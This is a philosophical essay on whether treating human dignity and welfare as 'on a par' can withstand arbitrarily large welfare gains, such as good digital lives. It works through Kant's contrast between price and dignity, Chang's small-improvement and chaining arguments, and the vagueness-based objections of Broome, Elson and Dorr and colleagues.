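# Can parity or rough equality between human dignity and welfare withstand arbitrarily large welfare gains?

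## Dignity, welfare and the claim that neither outweighs the other

Human dignity here means the standing of a person whom nobody may treat as a mere thing with a price. Welfare is how well a life goes for whoever lives it. The two can conflict because sometimes the only way to make other lives go better is to use someone as a thing. A modest gain in welfare seems a poor justification for that, but an enormous gain is harder to dismiss. Digital minds (minds that run on computers) could make the gain enormous, if they can live good lives.

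Some value theorists hold that two very different things can be "on a par" or "roughly equal", meaning that neither is better and that a small improvement to one does not make it better than the other. Applying this view to dignity and welfare seems to protect dignity without ranking it above everything else.

In a schematic example that separates dignity from welfare, an agent can choose Refuse, which leaves one person's dignity intact, or Accept(n), which violates that person's dignity and yields n years of good digital life that nobody would live under Refuse. Here n can be any number. For instance, the agent might hold a woman captive and experiment on her without her consent, with the digital lives depending on the results. What happens to her is the same for every n, and only the number of good years changes, so Accept(11) is better than Accept(10) by the value of one more good year.

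### Price and dignity

The contrast behind the example comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which holds that everything in a community of rational beings has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent. An umbrella has a price because another umbrella, or the money for one, makes up for its loss. Kant thinks human qualities can have a price too. Skill and diligence at work have a market price because they meet needs, and wit and a lively imagination have what he calls an affective price because they appeal to taste. What has dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Kant says that morality has dignity, and so does humanity so far as it is capable of morality.

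He connects dignity with the rule that one must never use persons, who are ends in themselves, merely as means. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means, but not merely as a means, because the driver has agreed to the trip for reasons of his own. A borrower who promises to repay a loan when he knows he cannot is using the lender merely as a means, because the lender could not share his purpose. The woman in Accept(n) is in the lender's position, but much worse off.

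Kant does not make it entirely clear whether dignity ranks above things with a price or cannot be compared with them at all. He sets the worth of a moral way of thinking "infinitely far above all price", which suggests a ranking, but in the same sentence he denies that anyone can calculate or compare it with price, which seems to rule one out. On either reading dignity has no equivalent, so no number of good years could be exactly as good as one person's intact dignity.

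The word "dignity" has meanings other than Kant's. According to *Dignity* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it mostly meant elevated rank until about 1830 to 1850, and it still has senses related to poise and integrity. Human dignity is the unearned worth or status that all human beings share equally. Some recent theorists, including Remy Debes, include in their definition of dignity that it is in some sense incommensurable with other values, so the contrast between dignity and price is not limited to Kant scholarship.

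Kant ascribes dignity to every rational being, so a digital mind that could reason morally would presumably have it too. Dignity and welfare still conflict in the example, because under Refuse nobody uses a digital mind as a thing. The only loss on the digital side is welfare, in the form of good years that nobody lives.

### Welfare and super-beneficiaries

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Some say pleasure, some say the satisfaction of preferences, and some give a list of goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. In the example, a good year is one that goes well by whichever account is right.

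The worry that one being's welfare could outweigh everyone else's claims predates serious discussion of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, quote the classic version, from Robert Nozick. In 1974 he imagined "utility monsters", who gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarians rank options by total welfare, so they seem bound to sacrifice everyone to the monster. Nozick found this unacceptable and counted it against utilitarianism.

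Shulman and Bostrom treat the monster as something that engineers might one day build. They replace the insulting name with "super-beneficiary", meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They distinguish this from a super-patient, a being with superhuman moral status, whose interests would count for more even if they were no stronger than ours. Human biology limits how long anyone can live and how much joy anyone can feel, but digital minds might escape those limits through numbers, speed of thought or intensity of feeling. The n years in Accept(n) could belong to one super-beneficiary or to a great many ordinary digital minds. Super-beneficiaries matter to the example because they would make a very large n achievable with fewer resources.

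This is a problem for anyone who gives welfare some weight, not only for utilitarians. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if nobody violated a moral constraint, beings with such strong interests could have better claims than humans to public aid and scarce resources. Accept(n) makes the problem harder by adding a violation.

Philosophers dispute whether any digital system has, or could ever have, welfare. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, describes a deep split between biological naturalists, who regard consciousness as a biological phenomenon and doubt that a machine could have it, and computational functionalists, who think the material makes no difference. If welfare requires experiences that feel good or bad, as McClelland assumes, then biological naturalists also have reason to doubt that a machine could have welfare. But Simon Goldstein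 and Cameron Kirk-Giannini, cited in *Artificial Persons* (2026), argue that leading theories of well-being and of mental states predict that some AI systems may have well-being without consciousness. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, believe that silicon could support a mind but call it "not obvious" whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to any degree.

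The argument about Refuse and Accept(n) concerns only what follows for dignity if good digital lives are possible. A reader who thinks they are impossible can substitute years of human life, because the difficulty comes from the size of n and doesn't depend on the lives being digital.

### How two things can compare

To say whether Refuse is better than Accept(n), we have to say in what respect. A job at a bank may be better than a job at a theatre for financial security and worse for a sense of purpose. The respect in which two things are compared is called the covering consideration. Ruth Chang's *Introduction* (1997), which opens a collection on the subject, argues that no comparison makes sense without one. Some comparisons also fail because the consideration doesn't apply to the things compared. It makes no sense to ask whether the number four is tastier than the colour blue, for example,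 because neither has a taste.

The covering consideration for comparing Refuse and Accept(n) is how morally good each option is, all things considered, including the wrong to the woman. Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that humanity's significance is a matter of status rather than value, in which case dignity is not a quantity of good that can be weighed against n years of life. He may be right, but the agent still has to choose between the two options. Chang allows covering considerations that concern duty, such as how well an option fulfils one's obligations, so the options can be compared without treating dignity as a quantity of good.

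The familiar value relations are "better than", "worse than" and "equally good". A raincoat that keeps water out is better for staying dry than one that leaks, and the leaky one is worse. Two copies of the same newspaper are equally good for reading the news. A small improvement can break exact equality. If one copy also contains a useful supplement, that copy is better.

In an example from Joseph Raz, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. Chang calls this reasoning the small-improvement argument. The two careers then look incommensurable.

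Writers use "incommensurable" in several ways. Chang reserves it for things that no common scale of units can measure precisely, and on her usage one option can still be morally better than an incommensurable one, just not better by 2.34 units. Raz uses it to mean that two things cannot be compared at all. In what follows, as in *Incommensurable Values* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two things are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not exactly equally good, whatever the reason.

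One explanation is that the two are incomparable, which means that they stand in no positive relation of value at all. "Better than" is a positive relation, since it tells us something affirmative about how two things relate; "not better than" only rules something out. Raz offers a case that many people will recognise. Someone proposes to pay you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month, and you are indignant. On Raz's account you do not think companionship is worth more than money. You think the two are not to be weighed against each other, and a person who did weigh them would lack something that companionship requires. (Chang suspects that there are no incomparable options anywhere.)

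Another explanation is parity, which Chang proposes as a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equal. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they worked in such different fields that calling them exactly equal would be odd. But they can be compared, because Mozart was plainly more creative than a hopeless painter, and painting is Michelangelo's field too. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity.

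James Griffin and Derek Parfit used the notion of rough equality instead, which Parfit later called imprecise equality. In Parfit's example, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. The novelist is neither better nor worse than the first poet, and the second poet is slightly better than the first. It need not follow that the second poet is better than the novelist. "Roughly equal" here does not mean that the gap is small or that the choice hardly matters. For Parfit, the imprecision would remain even if the judges knew all the facts. Chang insists that parity is a distinct relation and not a rough version of equality, though Parfit left his notion vague enough that the difference is hard to state precisely. The difference matters little for Refuse and Accept(n), because on either view a few more years need not make one option better than the other.

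### Three positions on the conflict

The strictest position gives dignity lexical priority over welfare. On this view, any amount of dignity outranks every amount of welfare, so Refuse is better than Accept(n) for every n. Welfare matters only in choosing between options that are equal in dignity. Griffin called this relation "trumping".

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, also rules out Accept(n), but he treats the protection of persons as a constraint on action rather than a goal to rank first. Someone aiming to minimize violations would violate one person to prevent two other violations, which Nozick's constraint forbids. His reason is that there are only separate people, with no social entity to enjoy the overall gain, and the person who is sacrificed gets nothing that outweighs her loss. The running example involves only one violation, so the constraint and the ranking both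 rule out Accept(n).

Lexical priority strikes many people as too rigid. If a petty humiliation takes any dignity from its victim, lexical priority implies that avoiding it matters more than a billion good years. Almost any large undertaking also carries some chance that someone will degrade someone else, so a planner who gave dignity this priority under uncertainty could hardly build a hospital. A defender can instead adopt what Griffin called discontinuity, on which only enough of one good outranks any amount of another. Large welfare gains could then outweigh petty humiliations, but the verdict on a grave violation such as the one in Accept(n) could stay the same however many lives were at stake.

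Someone who finds that intolerable may prefer a fixed rate of exchange. If one person's intact dignity is worth 10,000 good years, then Accept(9,999) is worse than Refuse, Accept(10,000) is exactly as good and Accept(10,001) is better. The comparison is no longer rigid, but dignity now has an equivalent, and so it has a price in Kant's sense. Raising the rate to a billion years doesn't answer this objection, because even the complaint that a rate is too low is at bottom a complaint about having a rate. Cass Sunstein's case against cost-benefit analysis, as Chang summarises it, has the same basis, since he holds that no monetary scale can precisely measure civil rights, love relationships or pristine beaches.

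Parity, or rough equality, looks like a way between the two. Suppose that Refuse and Accept(10,000) are on a par. Adding a year need not make accepting better than refusing, and removing one need not make it worse. No number of years has to be exactly equivalent to the woman's dignity, so parity can meet Kant's definition. Yet a defender of parity need not say that the smallest affront outweighs any number of good lives. Parity also suits a modest rule of choice that Amartya Sen called maximization. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurability, the rule requires only that one choose an option no worse than the alternatives. By that rule the agent may refuse, and nobody can object that she turned down something better. She may also accept, so parity gives weaker protection than a prohibition.

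Chang and Parfit illustrated parity and rough equality with artists and writers, and applying these relations to persons and their dignity is a further step. The improvements in their examples are also small. If dignity has lexical priority over welfare, the size of n makes no difference, whereas a fixed rate of exchange between them gives a known value of n at which the verdict changes. The definitions of parity and rough equality don't settle the effect of a very large improvement, and n has no upper limit. Even if Refuse and Accept(10,000) are on a par, it remains open whether Refuse and Accept(n) are still on a par when n is a billion or more.

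## The small-improvement argument and what it leaves open

Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist is one instance of an argument that philosophers have also applied to artists, drinks, holidays and moral duties. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives its general form. Take two things, A and B, and a slightly improved version of A, called A+, and compare all three in the same respect, such as goodness as a career. The argument then runs:

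1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows because "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that if one thing is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Suppose A and B were equally good. A+ is better than A, and A would be at least as good as B, so A+ would be at least as good as B. Since A+ is not better than B, B would also be at least as good as A+. But A would be at least as good as B, so A would be at least as good as A+, which contradicts the premise that A+ is better than A.

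Anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, calls this a conceptual truth. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, think that no two things are incommensurable, but they accept the argument's logic and give much the same proof. The dispute is about whether any real A, B and A+ make all three premises true.

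In Chang's main example, A is a career as a corporate lawyer and B is a career as a philosopher. Suppose neither is better as a career, and the lawyer's salary then rises by $1,000. The legal career is now slightly better than it was, but it hardly follows that it is better than the philosophical one. A critic might say that the money makes A better only as a legal career, while A and B are being compared as careers in general. Chang answers that the argument works just as well if we compare corporate law with public interest law and ask only which is the better legal career.

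Ronald de Sousa published the argument in 1974, in terms of preference and indifference. He used it to challenge expected utility theory's assumption that a rational person who compares two options must prefer one of them or be indifferent. Raz restated it in terms of value in the mid-1980s, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to the strength of moral requirements. Parfit, who credited conversations with Ronald Dworkin and Amartya Sen, used it in 1984 to motivate rough equality, as Griffin did two years later. Defenders of incomparability, rough equality and parity have all relied on the same premises.

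Raz called a one-sided improvement of this kind "the mark of incommensurability", though he thought some incommensurable options might lack it. Two options could fail to be equally good, with neither better than the other, even though any improvement to one would make it the better option. So if a small improvement makes one option better than the other, we cannot conclude that they were equally good before.

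### One dollar at a time

A critic can doubt the judgement about the lawyer and the philosopher, which concerns only one pair of careers. Chang therefore offers an abstract version of the argument that doesn't depend on any particular pair. It starts from the premise that, for some pairs of very different things, adding one dollar to the worse one cannot make it better than the other.

Take a career X and a very different career Y, and suppose that a single dollar of salary cannot turn a worse career into a better one. Adding enough dollars to X's salary makes X better than Y, and taking enough away makes it worse. A series of versions of X, each a dollar apart, connects these extremes. If every version were either worse or better than Y, a single dollar would at some point turn a worse career into a better one, contrary to the assumption. So at least one version, X*, is neither better nor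 worse than Y. If X* and Y were equally good, X* plus fifty cents would be better than Y, and X* minus fifty cents would be worse. Those two versions are only a dollar apart, so a dollar would again make the difference. X* and Y are therefore not equally good.

The same argument works with good years in place of dollars. If Accept(10,000) were exactly as good as Refuse, six more months of good life would make accepting better and six fewer would make it worse, so a difference of one year would be enough to turn accepting from the worse option into the better one. A defender of a fixed exchange rate will not find this odd, because near the right price, one dollar can turn a bad bargain into a good one. Denying that one year could have this effect is already close to Kant's view that dignity has no equivalent. The argument shows what that view implies but gives little independent support for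 it.

The abstract version also needs a series that starts below Y and ends above it, and Chang allows in a footnote that there might be no such series for some pairs. Someone who believes that no number of good years could make Accept(n) better than Refuse cannot build the series out of good years. She has to directly compare Refuse with a particular Accept(n), the kind of judgement Chang designed the abstract version to avoid.

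### Ignorance

Donald Regan objected to Raz that we may not know how such options compare. Very different things are hard to compare, so when neither career seems better, perhaps one of them is, or perhaps they are equally good and adding $1,000 to one would make it better.

Chang replies with a case in which ignorance seems impossible. Someone tastes a cup of Sumatra Gold coffee, which is sharp and pungent, and a cup of Pearl Jasmine tea, which is soothing and fragrant. Neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to her than the first cup did, but not better than the coffee. She is the authority on what tastes better to her, so it is hard to see what hidden fact could prove her wrong. (Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that the memory of the coffee may fade by the time one gets to the tea. She answers that two dresses seen side by side would do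 instead.)

A critic can accept this point about taste but reject it elsewhere, because nobody is the authority on the moral importance of someone's dignity the way a drinker is the authority on her tea. Chang's next example is closer to a moral question. An appointments committee has to decide which of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent. The members study the written work in detail, argue about it, collect opinions from around the world, and conclude that neither has shown more. Chang thinks they have positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence for the alternatives. A critic who thinks they are mistaken has to explain why careful people make this mistake so often.

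The reply is weaker for dignity than for philosophical talent. The committee's verdict was credible partly because its members agreed once they had looked at the evidence. But equally careful people disagree about Refuse and Accept(10,000), and a strict Kantian would say that refusing is plainly better. This disagreement does not prove that there is a hidden answer.

### Vagueness

Even if we knew all the relevant facts, "better" might be too vague to settle a comparison. Some people are borderline bald, and counting their hairs would not tell us whether they are bald. Comparisons can have borderline cases too. Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that this is partly because many comparisons combine several factors with no precise rate at which one makes up for another. If Hank has fewer hairs than Henry, but all of Henry's grow in a ring around his scalp, it may be indeterminate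 which of them is balder.

On this view, an exchange rate between dignity and welfare exists but is imprecise. Suppose the reasonable rates run from 5,000 to 50,000 good years for one person's intact dignity. At each rate, Accept(10,000) is better than Refuse, worse than it or exactly as good. Which relation holds depends on the rate, so it is indeterminate how the two options compare. The same is true of Accept(10,001). The apparent incommensurability is then indeterminacy about which of the three familiar relations holds.

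Rabinowicz explains how vagueness blocks the small-improvement argument. A+ can be determinately better than A while it is indeterminate both whether A and B are equally good and whether A+ is better than B. The third premise, that A+ is not better than B, is then neither true nor false. The critic needs it to be plausible, not just possible, that the comparisons at hand are indeterminate, since a premise that might have been indeterminate can still be true. This is plausible enough for dignity and welfare, and Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness.

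John Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. His main premise, the collapsing principle, applies to every comparative. For "better", the principle is that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y. Rabinowicz describes how Broome uses the principle against a view about adding people to the world, and the same steps apply to dignity. Suppose that Accept(10,000) is definitely incommensurable with Refuse, and that accepting becomes better at some larger n. The boundary is presumably not sharp, so for some number, say 50,000, it is indeterminate whether Accept(50,000) is better than Refuse. But it is definitely false that Refuse is better than Accept(50,000), because Refuse isn't better even than Accept(10,000), which is worse than Accept(50,000). The collapsing principle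 then implies that Accept(50,000) is definitely better than Refuse, which contradicts the supposition that this is indeterminate. So either the boundary is perfectly sharp, which is hard to believe, or nothing is definitely incommensurable.

The argument still applies if one denies that there is an upper boundary. Accept(n) is surely worse than Refuse when n is tiny, so there is a lower boundary, and if it is vague, the same contradiction arises there.

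The weak point is the collapsing principle. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, imagined two philosophers, Alf and Beth, who match in everything that clearly makes someone a good philosopher, but Alf has greater rhetorical skill. Beth is definitely not the better philosopher. There may be no definite answer to whether Alf is better, because it is unclear whether rhetorical skill counts. The principle nonetheless implies that he definitely is.

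Dorr and colleagues also reject the principle, though they share Broome's hostility to incommensurability. In their example, someone is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The statue is definitely not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, so the principle also implies that the bronze and crown together are heavier than the statue. Both could be true only if just part of the crown belonged to the statue, which is not the case.

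The vagueness view can do without the principle. Elson defends it as the simpler hypothesis, since evaluative words are vague anyway and anyone who posits a further kind of value relation needs a reason to do so. Chang's main reason for positing one is that a coin toss is good enough when we have to classify a borderline case as bald or not bald, but it can't settle whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than bringing about great happiness. Two people who answered the second question differently would have a real disagreement. Chang calls what the toss leaves open "resolutional remainder".

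Dorr and colleagues doubt that this separates the two phenomena. They imagine a sequence of careers that alternates between two kinds and runs from bad to good, where no career seems better or worse than the next. Anyone with that impression will also want to deny that, in any neighbouring pair, one career is good and the other is not. Together those denials imply that either all the careers are good or none are, which is absurd. So "good" must be vague somewhere in the sequence, yet we cannot settle by fiat where good careers begin, just as we cannot settle by fiat how neighbouring careers compare. Chang allows that there might be a kind of vagueness whose borderline cases always stay open to argument, but says that its defenders have yet to explain it. If there is such a kind, moral comparisons are likely to involve it, so the coin toss does not rule out the vagueness view for Refuse and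 Accept(n).

### Full comparability

Dorr and colleagues hold that whenever two things can each have a place in a comparison, one of them is at least as good as the other. They argue partly from ordinary inferences. Told that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, everyone infers that Kyle's is better. If the papers were incommensurable, that inference would be a mistake, because the premise would be true and the conclusion false.

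They also rely on the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good, which they call Strong Monotonicity. A believer in incommensurability can keep this principle only by denying that one of two incommensurable careers could be good and the other not good, and it is hard to see what would rule out such a pair. Carlson and Risberg (2025), in *In defense of value incomparability*, contest the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defend the possibility that some things are incomparable in value.

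The inference about the two papers is less persuasive when applied to dignity. Someone who takes Raz's view of companionship and money can say that accepting isn't as good as refusing and that refusing isn't as good as accepting, without inferring that each is better than the other. Dorr and colleagues would reply that by "isn't" she means "isn't definitely", and they point out that philosophers often hedge when describing such cases.

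They also suggest that small improvements may change the standard of comparison. A hiring committee may call two CVs equally good, and it would be pedantic to object that one more class as a teaching assistant would have made one of them better. The committee is using a coarse standard, and attention to tiny differences replaces it with a finer one. If the same shift happens between the premises of the small-improvement argument, no single standard makes them all true. This diagnosis fits the CVs better than it fits dignity, because it implies that Refuse and Accept(10,000) are equally good by the coarse standard, and few people who hesitate between them would say that.

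*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses insensitivity to small improvements as a premise against incomparability. From this and several other principles, it concludes that no two lives are incomparable for the person who would live them. One of those principles is that swapping one person's life for an incomparable life makes the two outcomes incomparable. A defender of parity could accept this conclusion about lives, because the conflict in the running example is between a wrong to one person and good lives for others.

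If Dorr and colleagues are right, parity provides no middle position between lexical priority and an exchange rate. For every n, Accept(n) would be worse than, exactly as good as, or better than Refuse. Each added year makes accepting better, so if accepting were ever as good as refusing, one more year would make it better than refusing. Dignity could therefore withstand every n only if Refuse were always better.

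### From small gains to large ones

Even if the small-improvement argument survives these objections, two of its three premises are controversial. In the running example, the premises are that Accept(10,000) is neither better nor worse than Refuse, that Accept(10,001) is better than Accept(10,000), and that Accept(10,001) is not better than Refuse. The example guarantees the second premise, but lexical priority conflicts with the first, and an exchange rate of exactly 10,000 conflicts with the third. The argument therefore gives defenders of those views no reason to reconsider. People who accept all three premises should conclude that 10,000 good years and the woman's intact dignity are not exactly equal in value.

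Each premise concerns at most one added year. The premises would all be true if Accept(n) were worse than Refuse below 5,000 years, neither better nor worse from 5,000 to 50,000, and better beyond that. They would also all be true if Accept(n) were worse below 5,000 years and neither better nor worse from 5,000 years up, however large n became.

Repeating the small-improvement argument year by year does not show that no number of years could make accepting better than refusing. That conclusion needs the much stronger premise that one more year *never* turns an option that isn't better than Refuse into one that is. The same reasoning would show that no salary could make a legal career better than a philosophical one, and that no number of hairs could stop a man from being bald. Chang starts from the weaker claim that one dollar cannot take a career from worse to better, and she points out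 that repeating it does not show that no number of dollars could. Suppose accepting is neither better nor worse than refusing from 5,000 to 50,000 years. Then one year takes it out of the range where it is worse, and a much later year takes it into the range where it is better, but no single year does both.

Carlson (2003) distinguishes total from partial incomparability. Two kinds of thing are totally incomparable if nothing of one kind is better than, worse than or equal to anything of the other. They are partially incomparable if this holds for only some pairs, as is probably the case with careers. A very successful career as a stuntman may well be better than a very poor one as a philosopher, though neither is better when the two are about equally successful. The small-improvement argument needs only one pair, so it cannot show how far the incommensurability extends. *Incomparability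 and the Huge Improvement Arguments* treats "huge-improvement" variants as arguments in their own right. It also argues that some options that combine a positive feature with a negative one may be neither positive, negative nor even fairly neutral overall. Accept(n), which combines good lives with a grave wrong, could be such an option.

The vagueness view leaves the same question open. If the reasonable exchange rates run from 5,000 to 50,000 years, Accept(n) is determinately better than Refuse for every n above 50,000, because it is better at every reasonable rate. If instead the reasonable rates have no upper bound, Accept(n) never becomes determinately better. We know that the borderline cases of baldness have a limit, because nobody with a full head of hair is one of them. A defender of the vagueness view would still have to show that the borderline cases in comparing dignity with welfare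 have a limit too.

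## Why a large enough difference usually ends parity

If two careers are on a par, raising the pay of one by $1,000 may not make it better than the other. A large enough raise usually does, and a large enough pay cut usually makes it worse. Large differences can settle comparisons even between things of very different kinds. Chang illustrates this with Talentlessi, an imaginary sculptor who is very bad at his art. Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, even though music and sculpture are different arts with no common unit of measurement.

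Chang calls this a "nominal-notable" comparison because it sets a pitiful example of one kind beside a superb example of another. Such comparisons nearly always have a clear answer. The same is true in reverse, since Michelangelo was more creative than someone who can barely write a tune. So two artists are hard to compare when both are very good in their different ways, not simply because one makes music and the other sculpture. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang describes two careers that are on a par as "in the same neighborhood" of goodness as careers. On that description, a large enough change to one of them should take it out of the neighbourhood and end the parity.

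### From Talentlessi to Michelangelo

Talentlessi also has a part in Chang's argument that parity exists. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and that they are not equally creative. Many philosophers would conclude that the two are incomparable. Chang replies by imagining a series of sculptors between Talentlessi and Michelangelo, in which each is exactly like the one before except for a small improvement in a single respect of creativity. Her "chaining argument" then runs as follows:

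1. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is more creative.
2. A series of small improvements, each in one respect, leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo.
3. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with the next.
4. So Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

By hypothesis, Mozart is neither better nor worse than Michelangelo, and the two are not equally good. If they are comparable, some fourth relation must therefore hold between them. Chang concludes that they are on a par.

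The third premise applies what Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. According to this principle, if two very different things are comparable, a small difference in one respect cannot make them incomparable. Chang finds it hard to believe that a slight change to a hang-gliding career could make it incomparable with a legal career if the two were comparable before. She suggests that there is some difference in value between comparable things, even if it is zero, as it is between equally good things, while there is no such difference between incomparable things, not even zero. A tiny change seems too small to eliminate that difference.

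Chang does not assume that comparability is transitive. If she did, she could skip the series and infer that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo, because Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi and Talentlessi with Michelangelo. Nor does she need each sculptor to be better overall than the one before, since a small gain in one respect might be excessive and make the whole slightly worse.

Chang restricts the principle to comparisons in which we balance one respect against another, as we balance a high salary against a pleasant office. Some comparisons follow a rule instead. Many economists from the 1930s onwards thought nobody could compare one person's well-being with another's, but they could still rank states of society by the Pareto rule, on which one state is better than another if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Suppose you have 10 units of well-being and I have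 9 in one state, while you have 9 and I have 10 in another. The two states are incomparable under this rule, but if your 9 rises to 10, the second becomes better. A small change in one respect has then made the difference between incomparability and comparability.

A series of small changes can also introduce a new value. Chang imagines a lawyer whose salary rises in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, then the average income of the richest one per cent of American households. At some point the lawyer joins the upper class. If that matters to the comparison with hang gliding, the careers in the series no longer differ only in salary, and the principle doesn't cover every step. Chang answers that she needs only one series without this problem, and that the sculptors seem to provide it. In other cases, one can sometimes add a little of the new value to the earlier members of the series, or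 improve one of the two things being compared while worsening the other until the comparison becomes clear.

### The sorites objection

The chaining argument resembles the sorites fallacy. A sorites argument might conclude that someone with a million pounds is not rich, because someone with £1 is not rich and one more pound never makes a person rich. The fallacy depends on the vagueness of "rich".

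Chang points out that arguments of this form aren't always fallacies, since mathematicians use them to prove things about all the natural numbers. She also suggests that "comparable" isn't vague, because it doesn't come in degrees as "rich" does. She isn't sure this settles the matter, so she relies mainly on arguments that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative", such as the one about the coin toss. In *Vague Disagreements*, Magnell (2024) replies that defenders of vagueness need not accept that an arbitrary decision can always settle a borderline case.

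Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, grants Chang's arguments about Mozart and Michelangelo for the sake of discussion and finds vagueness elsewhere. Suppose the two are definitely incomparable, Talentlessi is definitely worse than Mozart, and the boundary between sculptors who are worse than Mozart and those who are incomparable with him is vague. Chang's principle that a small improvement cannot create incomparability would then seem compelling for the same reason that a single pound seems unable to make anyone rich, and it would be misleading in the same way. If the boundary is instead sharp, one small improvement does create incomparability, and the principle is false. An opponent who believes in a sharp boundary therefore has no reason to grant the principle. If Chang could establish it independently, that alone would refute the opponent, and the series of sculptors would be unnecessary.

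Chang replies that "comparable" could hardly be vague unless one of the relations that make things comparable were vague too. But on Elson's view one of those relations is vague, because near the boundary it is vague whether a sculptor is *worse* than Mozart. Chang's arguments against vagueness concern Michelangelo, who is well past that boundary, so they do not show that the boundary is sharp, and Elson's objection still stands.

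Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, objects that the principle begs the question and leaves very little room for incomparability. If every difference consists of small differences in single respects, then anything comparable with one member of a series is comparable with them all, which is what an opponent denies. Chang answers that incomparable things also differ in value-relevant ways, and that those differences presumably break down into small steps too, so the principle doesn't rule out incomparability by definition. She adds that she never claimed it holds everywhere, and invites readers to consider cases such as Mozart and Michelangelo. Her reply shows that the principle is not an empty assumption, but someone who thinks those two artists are incomparable gets no new reason to believe it.

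The argument most needs support in the middle of the series. As Asgeirsson points out in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, we can see directly that Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, but our direct evidence weakens as the sculptors approach Michelangelo. Eventually, our only reason to think the next sculptor is comparable with Mozart is the principle itself. Asgeirsson also discusses a logic, developed by Elia Zardini, in which a chain of individually valid inferences can be invalid as a whole, so one could accept the principle and still reject the conclusion. Someone who accepts the conclusion could infer that Mozart and Michelangelo are equally creative, if she is more confident that only three relations exist than that the two are not equally creative.

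Elson does not claim to have refuted parity. It is obvious that a millionaire is rich, but the incomparability of Mozart and Michelangelo can't be treated as obvious because it is what the two sides dispute. The chaining argument therefore gives some support to parity but shouldn't persuade someone who already believes in incomparability. Both sides accept the comparison between Mozart and Talentlessi, so it is unaffected.

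### A single good day

The argument needs only one clear case to apply to dignity. If violating the woman yields one good day of digital life, refusing is plainly better. We can then add good days one at a time until the total reaches 10,000 years. If no added day can make the options incomparable, Accept(10,000) is comparable with Refuse. If it is also neither better nor worse than Refuse, and not exactly as good, the two are on a par.

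The argument works only if comparing dignity with welfare is a matter of balancing, and Chang says this has to be examined case by case. A clear verdict about one good day doesn't settle whether it is, since a strict Kantian also thinks refusing is better, though not because a day weighs too little.

A critic of balancing might turn to something like the Pareto rule. Suppose the good days go to a digital mind that exists whatever the agent chooses. Under this rule, violating the woman for nothing is worse than refusing, because she is worse off and nobody is better off. Violating her for any number of good days is incomparable with refusing, because the digital mind gains, so no amount of welfare ever outweighs her dignity. But the rule also implies that refusing is not better than sacrificing her for a single good day, which is hard to accept. Someone who thinks refusing is better in that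 case, but that larger gains are incomparable with her dignity, has to say that the incomparability begins at some point, sharply or vaguely.

It matters to Chang whether large gains are incomparable with dignity or on a par with it, because she thinks a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable. If Refuse and Accept(10,000) were incomparable, nothing could justify choosing either, whereas parity would leave justification possible. But both relations protect dignity equally from being outweighed, since neither makes accepting better.

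### No clear case at the other end

The chaining argument extends comparability from one step to the next. If it succeeds, Accept(n) is comparable with Refuse for every n, however large, but the argument doesn't establish how they compare. Accepting could be worse for every n, as lexical priority implies. It could also be worse at first and on a par with refusing from then on, or become better once n is large enough.

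The chain of sculptors has the same gap. It ends at Michelangelo, and it doesn't show that further improvements would produce a sculptor more creative than Mozart. When Elson draws the series, he includes a region for such sculptors, but he notes that they may be "merely possible".

In a footnote to *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang considers whether some goods might be so different that no series of small improvements could make any example of one better than any example of the other, and no series of small losses could make it worse. She thinks such cases are hard to find, because the usual suggestions fail once we compare a superb example of one kind with a pitiful example of the other. (She refers to an exchange in the 1970s between Laurence Tribe and James Griffin.)

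Dignity and welfare don't seem to be such a case either. Most people would think a billion good years better than sparing someone a petty slight, and sparing someone years of captivity better than giving somebody else one good day. But it doesn't follow that every affront can be outweighed by a large enough gain in welfare. The first comparison works because a petty slight is a trivial loss of dignity, and increasing the welfare gain does not make the woman's loss trivial.

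One could try to get from the slight to the captivity by making the affront a little worse at each step while keeping the gain fixed at a billion years. Chang's principle would imply that each affront remains comparable with the gain, but not that accepting remains better than refusing. Once the affront is severe enough, accepting might be only on a par with refusing.

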